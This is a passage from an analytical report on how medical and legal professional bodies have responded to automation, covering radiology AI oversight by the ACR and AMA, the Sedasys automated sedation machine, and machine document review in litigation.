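In February 2020 the FDA held a two-day workshop on AI in medical imaging, where several researchers and developers suggested ways to authorise autonomous systems. Howard Fleishon, chair of the College, and Bruce Haffty, chair of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), responded with a joint letter. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the systems under discussion included programs that pick out normal examinations or rule out critical diseases. Such programs would take a lot of work away from radiologists, because most screening examinations are normal.

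Their argument was mostly about evidence. Published research suggested that programs often did badly when patients varied, and hospitals use many different scanners and settings. Nobody had a reliable way to check that a program kept working over the years. Radiologists also use what they know about the patient and notice problems they weren't looking for. Fleishon and Haffty wrote that if companies wanted to remove the doctor, the public needed assurance that the software was as safe as the doctor it replaced. They thought this was "a long way off".

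The letter also cited a College survey, reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020). Only 30% of radiologists used AI in clinical practice. Of those who did, 93% said its results were inconsistent, and 95% would not use it unless a physician also read the images. These figures are better evidence of what radiologists thought about AI than of how well autonomous AI would work, because the respondents had an interest in the answer and were using programs that were not designed to work alone.

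Fleishon and Haffty asked for testing at many sites with varied patients and equipment, strict review before sale, and continuous monitoring afterwards, possibly through trusted third-party registries. According to Oakes (2020), in *Radiologists to FDA*, they also wanted the FDA to wait until more radiologists were using supervised programs, so that it could learn from their record. That record would be useful only if someone kept the software's original answers, because radiologists would otherwise correct its mistakes before anyone counted them.

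The two chairs specifically said that radiologists should keep reading screening mammograms. Later evidence has not contradicted them, since even the triage rule in the MASAI trial required at least one radiologist to read every mammogram.

The societies did welcome one autonomous use, in which software would check scans taken for another reason, such as an accident, for emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis and send the results straight to the patient's record. Radiologists often see these conditions, but the findings get buried in their reports. This software would raise the same doubts about how well it performs on different scanners and over time. A false alarm about osteoporosis does less harm than a missed cancer, which may justify treating this use differently. But a radiologist would still read every scan, so the letter doesn't show how the societies would judge evidence for software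 that read scans in a radiologist's place.

### From a registry to accreditation

The College already had a Data Science Institute, founded in 2017, and over the next few years the institute built much of the monitoring system that the letter had asked for:

| Programme | What it covers | What it offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Central | Products the FDA has cleared | A catalogue with information on each product |
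| ARCH-AI | A hospital or practice | Recognition for managing AI responsibly |
| Assess-AI | A tool's performance at one site | Comparison with other sites that use AI for the same task |
| Practice parameter | The whole process of choosing and using AI | Written guidance |
| Accreditation (under discussion) | A hospital or practice | Certification, as for scanners |

ARCH-AI (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI) recognises the site rather than the software it uses. A hospital could therefore earn recognition while using a mediocre product, as long as it tested and monitored that product properly.

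Alongside the practice parameter, the ACR (2026) announced details of Assess-AI, a registry that collects anonymised data from practices. For each examination, the registry compares the software's output with the radiologist's written report. A large language model extracts the report's finding, such as whether the patient had bleeding in the brain. If the output and the report differ, the practice can look up the case and investigate. The registry covers about a dozen uses, including clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs and breast density.

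The College calls the extracted findings "surrogate labels", and they have the usual weakness of surrogates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding. The software flags 44 of them. The radiologist, who has seen its output, reports those 44 and two more, and misses the other four. The registry then finds 46 reports of bleeding and measures the software against those:

Measured sensitivity: 44 / 46 = 96%
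True sensitivity: 44 / 50 = 88%

The registry can't detect errors that the software and the radiologist share, and radiologists who trust the software too much will repeat more of its errors. It should still work well for detecting a sudden drop in the software's accuracy after an update or a change of scanner, because the radiologists' reports would probably not worsen at the same time. A slow decline in both the software's accuracy and the reports would be much harder to detect.

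In comments to the FDA in February 2026, the ACR (2026) said the practice parameter was meant to inform an accreditation programme for AI, like the ones it runs for imaging equipment. The chair of its board later described the programme as a proposal that the College might build. Accreditation could matter far more than the rest of the list. If legislators made it a condition of operating, as they did for mammography, facilities would find the College's advice very hard to ignore. The College would also have a new source of income if it charged for AI accreditation, as it does for scanners.

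### What the practice parameter asks for

The American College of Radiology (ACR) issues practice parameters, which are its formal guidance on how to run a service. Its Council approved one on AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, at the ACR's annual meeting in May 2026. ACR parameters normally take effect on 1 October. The ACR's announcement gives the main requirements, but some of the detail below comes from the draft that went to the Council, so the final wording may differ.

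Suppose a radiologist wants her hospital to buy software that flags bleeding on head scans. She takes the request to an AI governance group, which includes at least one imaging physician and technical, legal and administrative staff. The software's maker should have no part in the decision, and neither should she if she belongs to the group. The group keeps an inventory of every AI tool in use, with its version, intended purpose and test results.

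The hospital then tests the software on its own scans before relying on it, a step called local acceptance testing. The group decides in advance what performance it will accept. The test scans should come from different machines and include some of poor quality. Staff can run the test on a separate system or let a few radiologists try the software first.

Once the software is in use, the hospital logs how often radiologists accept, reject or overrule it, checks its accuracy for different groups of patients, and compares its results with other sites' through a registry such as Assess-AI. By then, the group should have decided who has the authority to take the software offline. The College also tells sites in its announcement to write stop rules. The draft suggests specific triggers for children, such as a marked fall in accuracy or radiologists repeatedly overruling the software.

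These rules are a serious attempt to deal with drift and differences between sites. Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when researchers ran it at British sites, and a hospital would discover such a problem by testing the system locally. A stop rule also lets someone at the hospital stop using the system the same afternoon, which is faster than the colonoscopy panels or the American Diabetes Association could act.

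The draft parameter sets no minimum accuracy and does not call for evidence that patients benefit, so one hospital could reject a product that another accepts on the same results. It instructs practices to retrain users after every new version but does not clearly instruct them to repeat the acceptance test.

Small practices will also struggle to notice a decline. If a practice sees four brain bleeds a month and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the software will miss one extra bleed every two and a half months on average, which looks like bad luck. Pooling data from many sites is the obvious remedy and the best argument for the registry. But the ACR told the FDA that practices receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI, and that most, especially small ones, would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

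The parameter covers tools that the FDA doesn't regulate, including some generative AI, and recommends extra review for them. It excludes software that builds the image and software used only for business tasks such as billing.

The College says that its practice parameters are educational and do not set a legal standard of care, and it cautions against using them in lawsuits. Courts have treated this disclaimer inconsistently. In a 2003 Arizona case, a concurring opinion said that published guidelines from specialty societies can help establish a doctor's duty to a patient. In 2013, medical societies in Iowa fought the state's nursing board over fluoroscopy, a kind of live X-ray. The Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat a College standard as a national rule on who may perform it, and cited the College's own description of its standards. The disclaimer protects radiologists who depart from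 the guidance, but it also makes the guidance less useful for stopping other professions from doing radiologists' work.

### The qualified end-user

The American College of Radiology's *Model Legislative Language* (2024) is a draft statute that would allow only a "qualified end-user" to use an AI device that helps to interpret medical images. This user would have to be a licensed physician who can interpret the images without the device, is trained to use it and can judge whether its output is valid. The physician would have to check the output before anyone makes a decision about the patient's care. Hospitals could not pressure the physician to accept the output and would have to record how often physicians overrule it.

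The practice parameter recommends the same limit on who uses AI. The AMA's standing policy defines a "qualified human" in nearly the same words but allows a few exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints that policy, under which specialty societies should set the standards for AI in their own fields.

There is a good safety argument for this rule, because someone who can't read a scan is unlikely to notice when the software misreads it and can't carry on when the system goes down. The ban on pressure from employers is also valuable, because a hospital that has paid for software to speed up reading will not want radiologists to spend long disagreeing with it. But the rule depends on physicians keeping the skill, and the Polish colonoscopy study raised some doubt about whether they will.

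The FDA rejected a version of the safety argument in 2026. Harrison.ai, an AI company, had asked the agency to let manufacturers sell certain new radiology products without review if they already had a similar product on the market. The company claimed that radiologists would readily detect any change that made a product unsafe. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency refused the request on 1 April, pointing out that a physician looking at a screening mammogram often can't tell a correct mark from a false one until the patient has had a biopsy.

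The agency's records also showed that, over several years, it had put on hold every application for one type of CAD product that it eventually cleared. The reasons always included problems with performance tests or results. Many of the manufacturers had an earlier authorisation. A local governance group would be unlikely to find all such problems by itself.

Of the two radiology societies, the RSNA (2026) opposed the petition outright, warning that failures of radiology AI "may be silent" because the software can miss a finding without appearing to malfunction. The ACR took no clear side but listed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition. It wanted to keep the petition's rule that users be able to read the images unaided, and it wanted manufacturers to sell only to sites enrolled in a national registry, such as its own Assess-AI. Both conditions would have made products safer, but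 they would also have reserved the software largely for ACR members and sent customers to the ACR's registry.

The College also suggested that if only qualified physicians used these products, the FDA could consider assessing only the software's accuracy, without requiring proof that readers do better with it. This suggestion is harder to defend, because qualified radiologists did not become more accurate when they used CAD in mammography. Reader studies are the closest thing to a test for that problem before a product goes on sale.

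The rule looks most like a defence of professional jurisdiction where it keeps AI from people who can't do the work themselves, since they may have the most to gain from it. A nurse practitioner in a rural clinic could not use software to read a chest scan, however strong the evidence of its accuracy, because the definition depends on the user's licence and training. A rule concerned only with safety would probably allow wider use of a product that performed well.

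The College's model bill has an optional version that covers all of medicine, not just imaging. It would require review by a physician who could carry out the same diagnosis or treatment without AI. On a plain reading, this would end autonomous eye screening in primary care, since few family doctors can diagnose retinopathy from a photograph. The American Academy of Ophthalmology, which applied for that test's billing code, would presumably object.

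The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a policy group in Texas, takes the opposite position. It states that regulations must not protect the economic interests of "human incumbents", and compares clinical AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who won authority to do work once reserved for doctors. The comparison is a useful warning about doctors' motives, but it understates the difference in scale, because a careless nurse practitioner harms the patients of one clinic while a faulty update can affect every clinic that uses the software.

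The College's draft makes practices and their physicians responsible for the care they give with AI, so radiologists can fairly ask for control over the software. The AMA's policy for autonomous systems puts liability for failures on the developer, and radiologists have a weaker case for control where the developer accepts that liability.

### Capacity, payment and the "human margin"

In a first column for members in 2026, the new chair of the ACR's board explained where radiologists should fit. The chair expects demand for imaging to grow at least as fast as the number of radiologists, so the profession can't meet it by working in the old way. Training positions are at a record high, though fewer people have been applying for them. The chair therefore welcomes AI as a way to relieve the pressure.

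The column's main idea is the "human margin", the part of the work where a radiologist's judgement makes the decisive difference to a patient. As AI improves at detecting, measuring and drafting, the chair wants radiologists to focus on weighing uncertain findings, taking responsibility for recommendations and talking to patients and other doctors. The chair warns that radiologists who treat AI defensively will be left with the tasks that are easiest to automate.

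This is close to Abbott's advice about passing on routine work. It differs from the 2020 letter more in tone than in substance, because the radiologist still supervises. The chair also says that even the most sophisticated models can't do the human part alone, a prediction for which the column gives no evidence. Accountability doesn't depend on this prediction, because a society can decide to hold a person responsible however good the software becomes.

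Radiologists can be fairly comfortable with AI for now because of the shortage. Those paid per scan can read more scans, and those on a salary may finish work on time. This may not last, because Medicare's fees depend partly on how long a service takes, and faster reading could eventually lower them. The chair says the College's AI staff are already working with its economics and government relations teams on billing codes and payment.

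### The American Medical Association's policies

Doctors outside radiology also use AI. In a 2026 AMA survey, 81% of physicians said they used it in their work, about twice the share in 2023, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*.

Delegates to the AMA's annual meeting in June 2026 adopted several policies on the subject, which Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, describes. What they asked for depended on who would be using the AI:

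- For autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that diagnose, prescribe or manage care, the AMA will press for laws requiring that they work at the direction of the treating physician. Their makers must also provide transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy.
- For tools that insurers use to review claims, the AMA wants an audit at least once a year and another after any material change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. Insurers should disclose the logic and evidence behind each refusal. The AMA also opposes letting such systems replace a physician's review.
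- For tools that write a doctor's notes, the AMA "highly recommended" training before use.

The strictest and most precise of these demands apply to the software most likely to cut doctors' payments, and the mildest apply to software that saves doctors time. Self-interest could explain this, but there is also a fair reason for it. A doctor can correct a bad note before signing it, while a patient may never learn why an insurer refused a treatment. The AMA is right to ask for repeat audits after material changes, and its case would be stronger if it asked for them for every clinical tool.

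The AMA has also had to respond to AI systems that work without a doctor. Utah is piloting a system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions independently. Before the June meeting, Roxanne Tyroch, a physician in the AMA's private practice section, proposed that the AMA draft laws against licensing AI or substituting it for a physician. In June the delegates ordered a study of licensing. By November the AMA had a policy, and its article on the subject is titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

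In between, the AMA published two frameworks. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the August framework insists that doctors remain central to patient care. The October framework covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (*AMA*, 2026). This principle is more promising than the qualified end-user rule because it implies that enough evidence could change what a system may do. It is compatible with refusing AI a licence, since a system might earn the authority to perform one task without becoming a physician.

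The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), written with 21 specialty societies and the consultancy Manatt Health, gives doctors questions to ask when choosing a product. The questions cover five topics: the tool's purpose and users, its training and test data, its risks, its performance, and how it fits into daily work and who monitors it. Under the guide, a doctor should be suspicious, for example, if a company reports only tests on old data, or claims that its product has no notable biases but gives no results for separate groups of patients.

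The guide is useful to a doctor who has to talk to a salesperson, but it does not rank kinds of evidence as GRADE does. Each practice must decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, so two careful doctors could ask every question in the guide and still make opposite decisions.

The American College of Physicians, the national society for internal medicine, similarly said in a 2024 policy paper that AI should complement clinicians' decisions, not replace them.

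### What Microsoft's study adds

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said in June that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that makes this claim harder to defend, at least for diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians were right 36% of the time, even with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

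These differences are large, and the emergency cases show that the system's advantage extended beyond rare conditions. But a simulation can't show what happens to patients. A real patient may forget a symptom or refuse a test, and a correct diagnosis is only a surrogate for recovery. The physicians were also generalists, whereas a hospital would normally call in a specialist for the hardest cases.

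A contest between AI and doctors also does not show whether a doctor should supervise the AI, which is what the AMA and the College recommend. The system gets 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong. If a supervising doctor corrected 36% of those errors, the same share of cases that the physicians solved overall, six more patients would get the correct diagnosis. That 36% is probably generous, since the cases the system gets wrong may be the hardest for doctors too. If the doctor also wrongly overruled a tenth of the system's 83 correct answers, eight patients would lose a correct diagnosis, and the overall results would be worse than without supervision.

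Supervision therefore improves diagnosis only if doctors can tell when the system is likely to be wrong. Some may be able to, particularly when they have examined the patient and the system has not. A trial that compared supervised and unsupervised AI on the same patients would test this directly. The medical societies have as much reason as Microsoft to want such a trial.

### Why not approve products?

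The AMA's evaluation guide states that it does not endorse any product. But in August 1997, the AMA had agreed to put its name on home health products made by Sunbeam, an appliance company, including blood pressure monitors, thermometers and heating pads. Under the exclusive five-year agreement, Sunbeam would pay the AMA a share of its sales. The AMA had no plans to test the products.

Doctors and newspapers objected as soon as the agreement became public, and the AMA soon tried to withdraw. Sunbeam sued, several senior AMA executives lost their jobs, and in 1998 the AMA paid the company $9.9 million to settle.

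A product seal can be credible even if companies pay for it. The American Dental Association's reviewers look at evidence before a toothpaste can carry its seal. Under the Sunbeam deal, the AMA's earnings would have risen with the company's sales, and the AMA had no test that products had to pass. A society that sold endorsements of AI products on those terms would have the same problem, and its members would find a bad algorithm harder to recognise than a bad thermometer.

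Even an honest product seal for AI would take a lot of work. Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025, or about five a week. To approve them individually, a society would have to test each one, retest it after every update, and still tell hospitals to check how it performs on their own scanners.

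## Automated sedation and the anesthesiologists who opposed it

Sedasys was a machine that gave patients the sedative propofol during routine endoscopy. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a division of Johnson & Johnson, designed it so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could sedate patients without an anesthesiologist in the room. The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed it, whereas ophthalmologists later helped bring autonomous eye screening into use. The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013, and Johnson & Johnson gave it up in March 2016. The anesthesiologists' opposition probably contributed to that decision, but the machine had other problems that might have been enough on their own.

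### How the machine worked

Americans who have a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy (an examination of the gullet and stomach) usually get one of two kinds of sedation. A nurse can give midazolam and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist can give propofol. Propofol wears off sooner, but a dose only slightly larger than the one that relaxes patients can stop their breathing. The review *Sedation in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that propofol also has no antidote, whereas a doctor can reverse midazolam with another drug. Propofol's American label restricts its use to people trained in giving general anesthesia.

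Ethicon wanted to make propofol safe in the hands of people without that training. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), Sedasys monitored blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness. To test responsiveness, it played a sound and vibrated a handset, which the patient had to squeeze in reply. The main dose rules were:

- The clinician entered a dose rate, which could start no higher than 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The machine calculated an opening dose from the patient's weight and gave it over three minutes.
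- The clinician had to wait three minutes between increases, and the size of an increase depended on how well the patient was responding.
- For moments of discomfort, the clinician could press a button to give an extra 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, at most once every 90 seconds.
- The machine gave no propofol unless oxygen was available, and it raised the oxygen flow when the patient's level fell.

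If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine sounded a yellow alarm, paused the propofol and resumed it at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If oxygen fell further or the patient stopped breathing, it sounded a red alarm and stopped the drug until the clinician restarted it. Low blood pressure also set off a red alarm, but the machine kept giving the drug because the cause might be something other than too much propofol.

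All of this automation was rule-based. Engineers set the thresholds in advance, and the machine did not learn from data. It could reduce the dose on its own but not increase it.

The extra-dose button was a large gap in these safeguards. It worked even during a red alarm, although the machine displayed a warning if the patient had low oxygen or had stopped breathing. In the main trial, clinicians used it in 77% of colonoscopies, and the extra doses made up 27% of the propofol. For a 70 kg patient, one press gave 17.5 milligrams, more than the machine would deliver in three minutes at the highest starting rate.

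### The pivotal trial

Ethicon first tested Sedasys on 96 patients in the United States and Belgium with an anesthesiologist present. It then ran a randomised trial without one, enrolling 1,000 adults at eight centres between March and October 2007. Half received propofol from Sedasys and half received the usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anesthesia gave the sedation under a gastroenterologist's direction.

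The main outcome was a score that combined how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. A patient at 85% for 20 seconds would score roughly 100 (5 points × 20 seconds).

| | Colonoscopy: Sedasys | Colonoscopy: usual sedation | Upper endoscopy: Sedasys | Upper endoscopy: usual sedation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
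| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Doctors' satisfaction (out of 100) | 92 | 76 | 92 | 77 |
| Minutes to recover | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The difference in the main score was significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. The colonoscopy result remained significant without the two centres that produced about four-fifths of the control group's total score. Based on the FDA's site averages, scores at the other six centres were about 2 with Sedasys and 23 without it.

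Among patients assigned to Sedasys, 12 of 496 (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 others (1.0%). This was the result that troubled the FDA, although chance could explain the difference. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) nevertheless announced that the machine "reduces risks associated with oversedation". This claim is defensible if it refers to low oxygen, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that fewer patients were oversedated.

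No patient in the Sedasys group died or went to hospital. With 496 patients, this means the true rate was unlikely to be above about 1 in 165, but deaths from sedation are far rarer than that. The trial provided fairly good evidence that the machine was better than a nurse with midazolam at keeping patients' oxygen levels up during colonoscopy. It provided no direct evidence on whether the machine was as safe as an anesthesiologist, because it had no group sedated by anesthesiologists.

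### A refusal, then approval with conditions

In May 2009 the FDA's advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approving the machine with conditions, although members were concerned about oversedation, the small number of centres and the use of a surrogate outcome. But the agency refused approval in 2010. It objected that patients had become too deeply sedated and that no study of patients' outcomes had shown that the proposed training would prepare nurses and gastroenterologists to deal with this. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal, according to *J&J's Ethicon Endo-Surgery Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review. Canada and Europe approved the machine, also in 2010.

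Ethicon appealed through a process that The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* calls rarely used. In May 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys for minimal to moderate sedation in adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. The limits on sedation depth and patient health came from the anesthesiologists' society's own scales. The person running the machine could have no other task during the procedure and had to take a training course developed by an international society of anesthesia specialists. Most importantly, an anesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available, and Ethicon was expected to include this requirement in its contracts with hospitals and clinics.

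The FDA offered a way to remove that last condition. Ethicon had to complete two studies in ordinary practice:

- In 866 patients, staff had to respond to every alarm. One confirmed failure would keep the condition in place.
- In 7,430 patients, an anesthesia professional could step in to rescue a patient's breathing at most once, and not because of a fault in the training.

The second number follows from the safety target. If one patient in 1,000 needed such a rescue, 7,430 sedations would lead to seven or eight rescues on average, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 0.5%. A pass would therefore have been strong evidence that the true rate was lower.

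This is close to what an alignment checkpoint would require, because the machine could operate independently only after passing a test with limits set in advance. But the FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated, and the agency apparently never lifted the condition.

### Safety and income

The American Society of Anesthesiologists' basic objection was that a machine could not match the care and diligence of a trained professional, according to *Case study*, a summary of Sedasys's failure by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The society's statement on propofol, quoting another source, stresses that the means to keep a patient's airway open and breathe for the patient must be immediately available. Sedasys could stop the drug and increase the oxygen, but it couldn't lift a patient's chin or use a breathing mask.

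Anesthesiologists did not all take the same side. Randy Hickle, who originated the idea for the machine, is an anesthesiologist, according to *Sedasys launches computer-assisted personalized sedation system* (Becker's ASC Review). Steven Shafer, a prominent Stanford anesthesiologist, chaired the panel that guided its development. The KevinMD commentary (2013) that mentions Shafer's role also concedes that severe harm might be rare with properly selected patients.

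Anesthesiologists had a lot of income at stake. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation at $2,000 per procedure with an anesthesiologist and $150 to $200 with Sedasys. The $2,000 figure is probably closer to what providers billed than to what insurers paid, so the real saving would have been smaller. Midazolam given by a nurse usually had no separate price, because Medicare then included it in the endoscopist's fee.

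The share of American outpatient colonoscopies involving anesthesia services rose from 16.7% in 2006 to 58.1% in 2015, according to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*. The review found that these services had added considerable expense with minimal effect on the usual measures of quality. A machine that let nurses give propofol threatened most of that growth.

The society's position looks mixed on the test of self-interest suggested earlier. It has long published guidelines for sedation by other doctors, and gastroenterology teams were already giving midazolam without an anesthesia professional on site. In the trial, patients sedated that way had low oxygen more often than patients on Sedasys, so demanding more supervision for the machine looks like a double standard. The best defence is that midazolam has an antidote and propofol doesn't, so a nurse who gives too much propofol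 has to keep the patient breathing until it wears off. That seems a sound reason for requiring help nearby until the larger studies were finished, but a poor one for opposing the machine indefinitely.

After the approval, the society became more cooperative. It set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions and planned meetings with Johnson & Johnson about supervision, training and further studies, according to *ASA launches response to FDA's approval of SEDASYS sedation system* (Becker's ASC Review). It then issued guidance for anesthesiologists and for directors of anesthesia at places adopting such machines, according to *ASA Releases Guidance on Sedation Using SEDASYS System* (Becker's ASC Review). A hospital's anesthesia director might well have been able to stop the hospital from buying Sedasys, though the society could not.

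### What gastroenterologists stood to gain

The trial gives the clearest evidence of gastroenterologists' views. They rated sedation with Sedasys about 16 points higher than sedation with their usual method. They knew which method they were using, so enthusiasm for a new machine may have raised the ratings. Colonoscopy patients recovered 3.6 minutes sooner with Sedasys, which would save 60 hours of recovery time over 1,000 procedures.

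Some gastroenterologists wanted to control propofol sedation themselves, with or without a machine. *Endoscopist-Directed Propofol as an Adjunct to Standard Sedation* describes 4,930 patients at a Montreal hospital, where seven gastroenterologists directed the use of propofol, mostly added to midazolam and fentanyl. According to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*, propofol is safe when doctors other than anesthetists give it, though the practice remains controversial.

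Gastroenterologists were the doctors best placed to choose Sedasys, but they often had little financial reason to do so. Those who already used an anesthesiologist usually paid nothing for this, since the anesthesiologist billed the insurer separately. Switching to Sedasys would save the insurer money but leave the endoscopy centre to pay for the machine and its disposable parts. Some practices also employed their own anesthesia staff and earned money from their fees.

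### Why Johnson & Johnson withdrew it

Sedasys went on sale in the United States in October 2014. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* had put the potential American market at 15 million procedures, but by mid-2015 only four hospitals were using the device, according to Gizmodo Australia. In May 2015 Ethicon began a recall, which the FDA placed in its most serious class. Some users had cleaned the control unit with unapproved methods that damaged its plastic, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*.

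Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that Ethicon said in March 2016 it was dropping the product to concentrate on "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities". Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* adds that the decision was part of a wider restructuring and that a company insider blamed poor sales. Poor sales would explain Ethicon's decision, but not why hospitals didn't buy the system.

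*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018), written by two anesthesiologists, gives three reasons, all to do with the machine. It could lighten sedation but not deepen it, its dosing schedule was too slow for busy endoscopy units, and moderate sedation did not satisfy patients or doctors. The point about speed is easy to believe, because in Ethicon's early studies the average procedure took less than seven minutes and the opening dose alone took three. The third reason fits poorly with the trial, where satisfaction was high. But the trial compared the machine with midazolam, and doctors used to an anesthesiologist giving deep sedation may have judged it differently. *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* (Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara, 2014) had warned before the launch that endoscopy often needs deep sedation and that the machine might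 even increase costs.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics gives "no market demand" as the root cause and lists the society's opposition and the small range of permitted procedures under it. Engadget also cites the society's campaign as one reason for the slow adoption.

These accounts support weak demand as the main explanation, with professional opposition as a contributing cause. Sedasys cost more than a nurse with midazolam and could not give the deep sedation that an anesthesiologist could. The requirement for an anesthesia professional on site removed much of the saving, especially at small endoscopy centres that would have had to hire one. The requirement probably also perpetuated itself, because it made the machine hard to sell, and weak sales made it hard to enrol the 8,296 patients needed to lift it.

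The society's influence is most plausible here, because anesthesiologists had raised safety concerns before the FDA's first refusal. But the FDA also had its own evidence of oversedation, and the advisory panel had independently asked for a dedicated person to watch the patient. Johnson & Johnson left the business despite approval in Canada and Europe, where the American society had much less influence. This counts somewhat against blaming the society, though demand there may have been low for other reasons. Sales figures from hospitals with supportive and hostile anesthesia departments would help separate the causes, but none seem to be public.

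### Automation since Sedasys

As of late 2026, the American Society of Anesthesiologists does not appear to have adopted a formal position on automated or AI-guided anesthesia. Its most specific recent demands concern insurance. The society's *ASA pushes for revisions to flawed WISeR model design* (2025) reports that it joined other specialty groups in asking for transparent algorithms in a Medicare programme that uses AI to decide whether to authorise treatments in advance.

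Other anesthesia groups have been fairly welcoming of AI. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *The Future of Anesthesia* predicts that AI will help connect monitors and drug pumps in closed loops, in which readings from the patient adjust the dose. The American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology's *AANA comment letter responding to the Department of Health & Human Services* states that AI already adds value in monitoring systems that detect deterioration earlier. Nurse anesthetists also earn income from sedation, so their support for AI that helps with monitoring is weak evidence of how they would receive another Sedasys.

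Some trial evidence favours AI in a supporting role. *Evaluating the effect of an artificial intelligence system* reports a randomised trial of ENDOANGEL during endoscopy under sedation. Patients in the AI group woke and recovered sooner and had fewer adverse events.

Anesthesiologists are using more automation themselves. In TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026*, recorded at the society's annual meeting in October, the anesthesiologist Shahid Ali described a system for inhaled anesthetics that is now available in the United States. The clinician chooses a target, the machine adjusts the vapor and gas flow to reach it, and the automation disengages if conditions become unsafe. Pumps that do a similar job for propofol are common abroad, but the FDA still hasn't approved them.

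## Machine review of documents in litigation

Software that sorts documents for a lawsuit needs no prior approval, unlike the medical tools described so far, which needed the FDA's permission before a company could sell them. A judge will usually examine a lawyer's decision to use it only if the other side complains. American judges have accepted such software since 2012, and in 2026 one let LinkedIn use generative AI to decide which documents were relevant, with people checking only samples. Professional groups supplied guidance and some of the research but never formally approved a product.

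### The task and how to measure it

During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. A request might cover everything a company wrote about destroying records. The company's lawyers then have to find the responsive documents (those that match the request) and hold back privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice. A large company may have millions of emails to search. Bloomberg Law's *Under Fire* puts document review at 50 to 90% of the cost of discovery.

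The federal rules require a lawyer to sign a certificate that the response rests on a reasonable inquiry, but they don't require the response to be perfect. They treat an incomplete answer as a failure to answer, but also limit searches that would cost more than they are worth.

In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers first label a sample of documents as responsive or not. The software learns from those labels and ranks the rest, as Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* explains. In a version called continuous active learning, the lawyers read the highest-ranked documents next, and the software learns from each new label. They stop when few of the documents they read are responsive. The lawyers may read everything the software selects before handing it over, or rely on the selection.

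Two numbers describe the result. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, and precision is the share of the documents it found that are relevant. Suppose a system searches 1,000,000 documents and returns 120,000, of which 90,000 are relevant. Lawyers then read a random sample of the 880,000 it rejected and find that 1% are relevant:

Precision: 90,000 / 120,000 = 75%
Missed: 880,000 × 1% = 8,800
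Recall: 90,000 / (90,000 + 8,800) = 91%

The 1% is an estimate. If the lawyers read 2,400 rejected documents and found 24 relevant ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 1.5%. The system would then have missed roughly 5,600 to 13,000 relevant documents, and its recall would be roughly 87% to 94%.

The elusion rate is the share of rejected documents that are relevant. A system can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. If 10,000 of a million documents were relevant, a system that returned nothing would have an elusion rate of 1% and a recall of zero.

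### The evidence that changed lawyers' minds

Lawyers used to rely on keyword searches and on reading, and researchers found problems with both. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search system on just under 40,000 documents from a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, which experienced paralegals turned into searches. The lawyers could ask for unlimited new searches and stopped only when they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents. On the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents.

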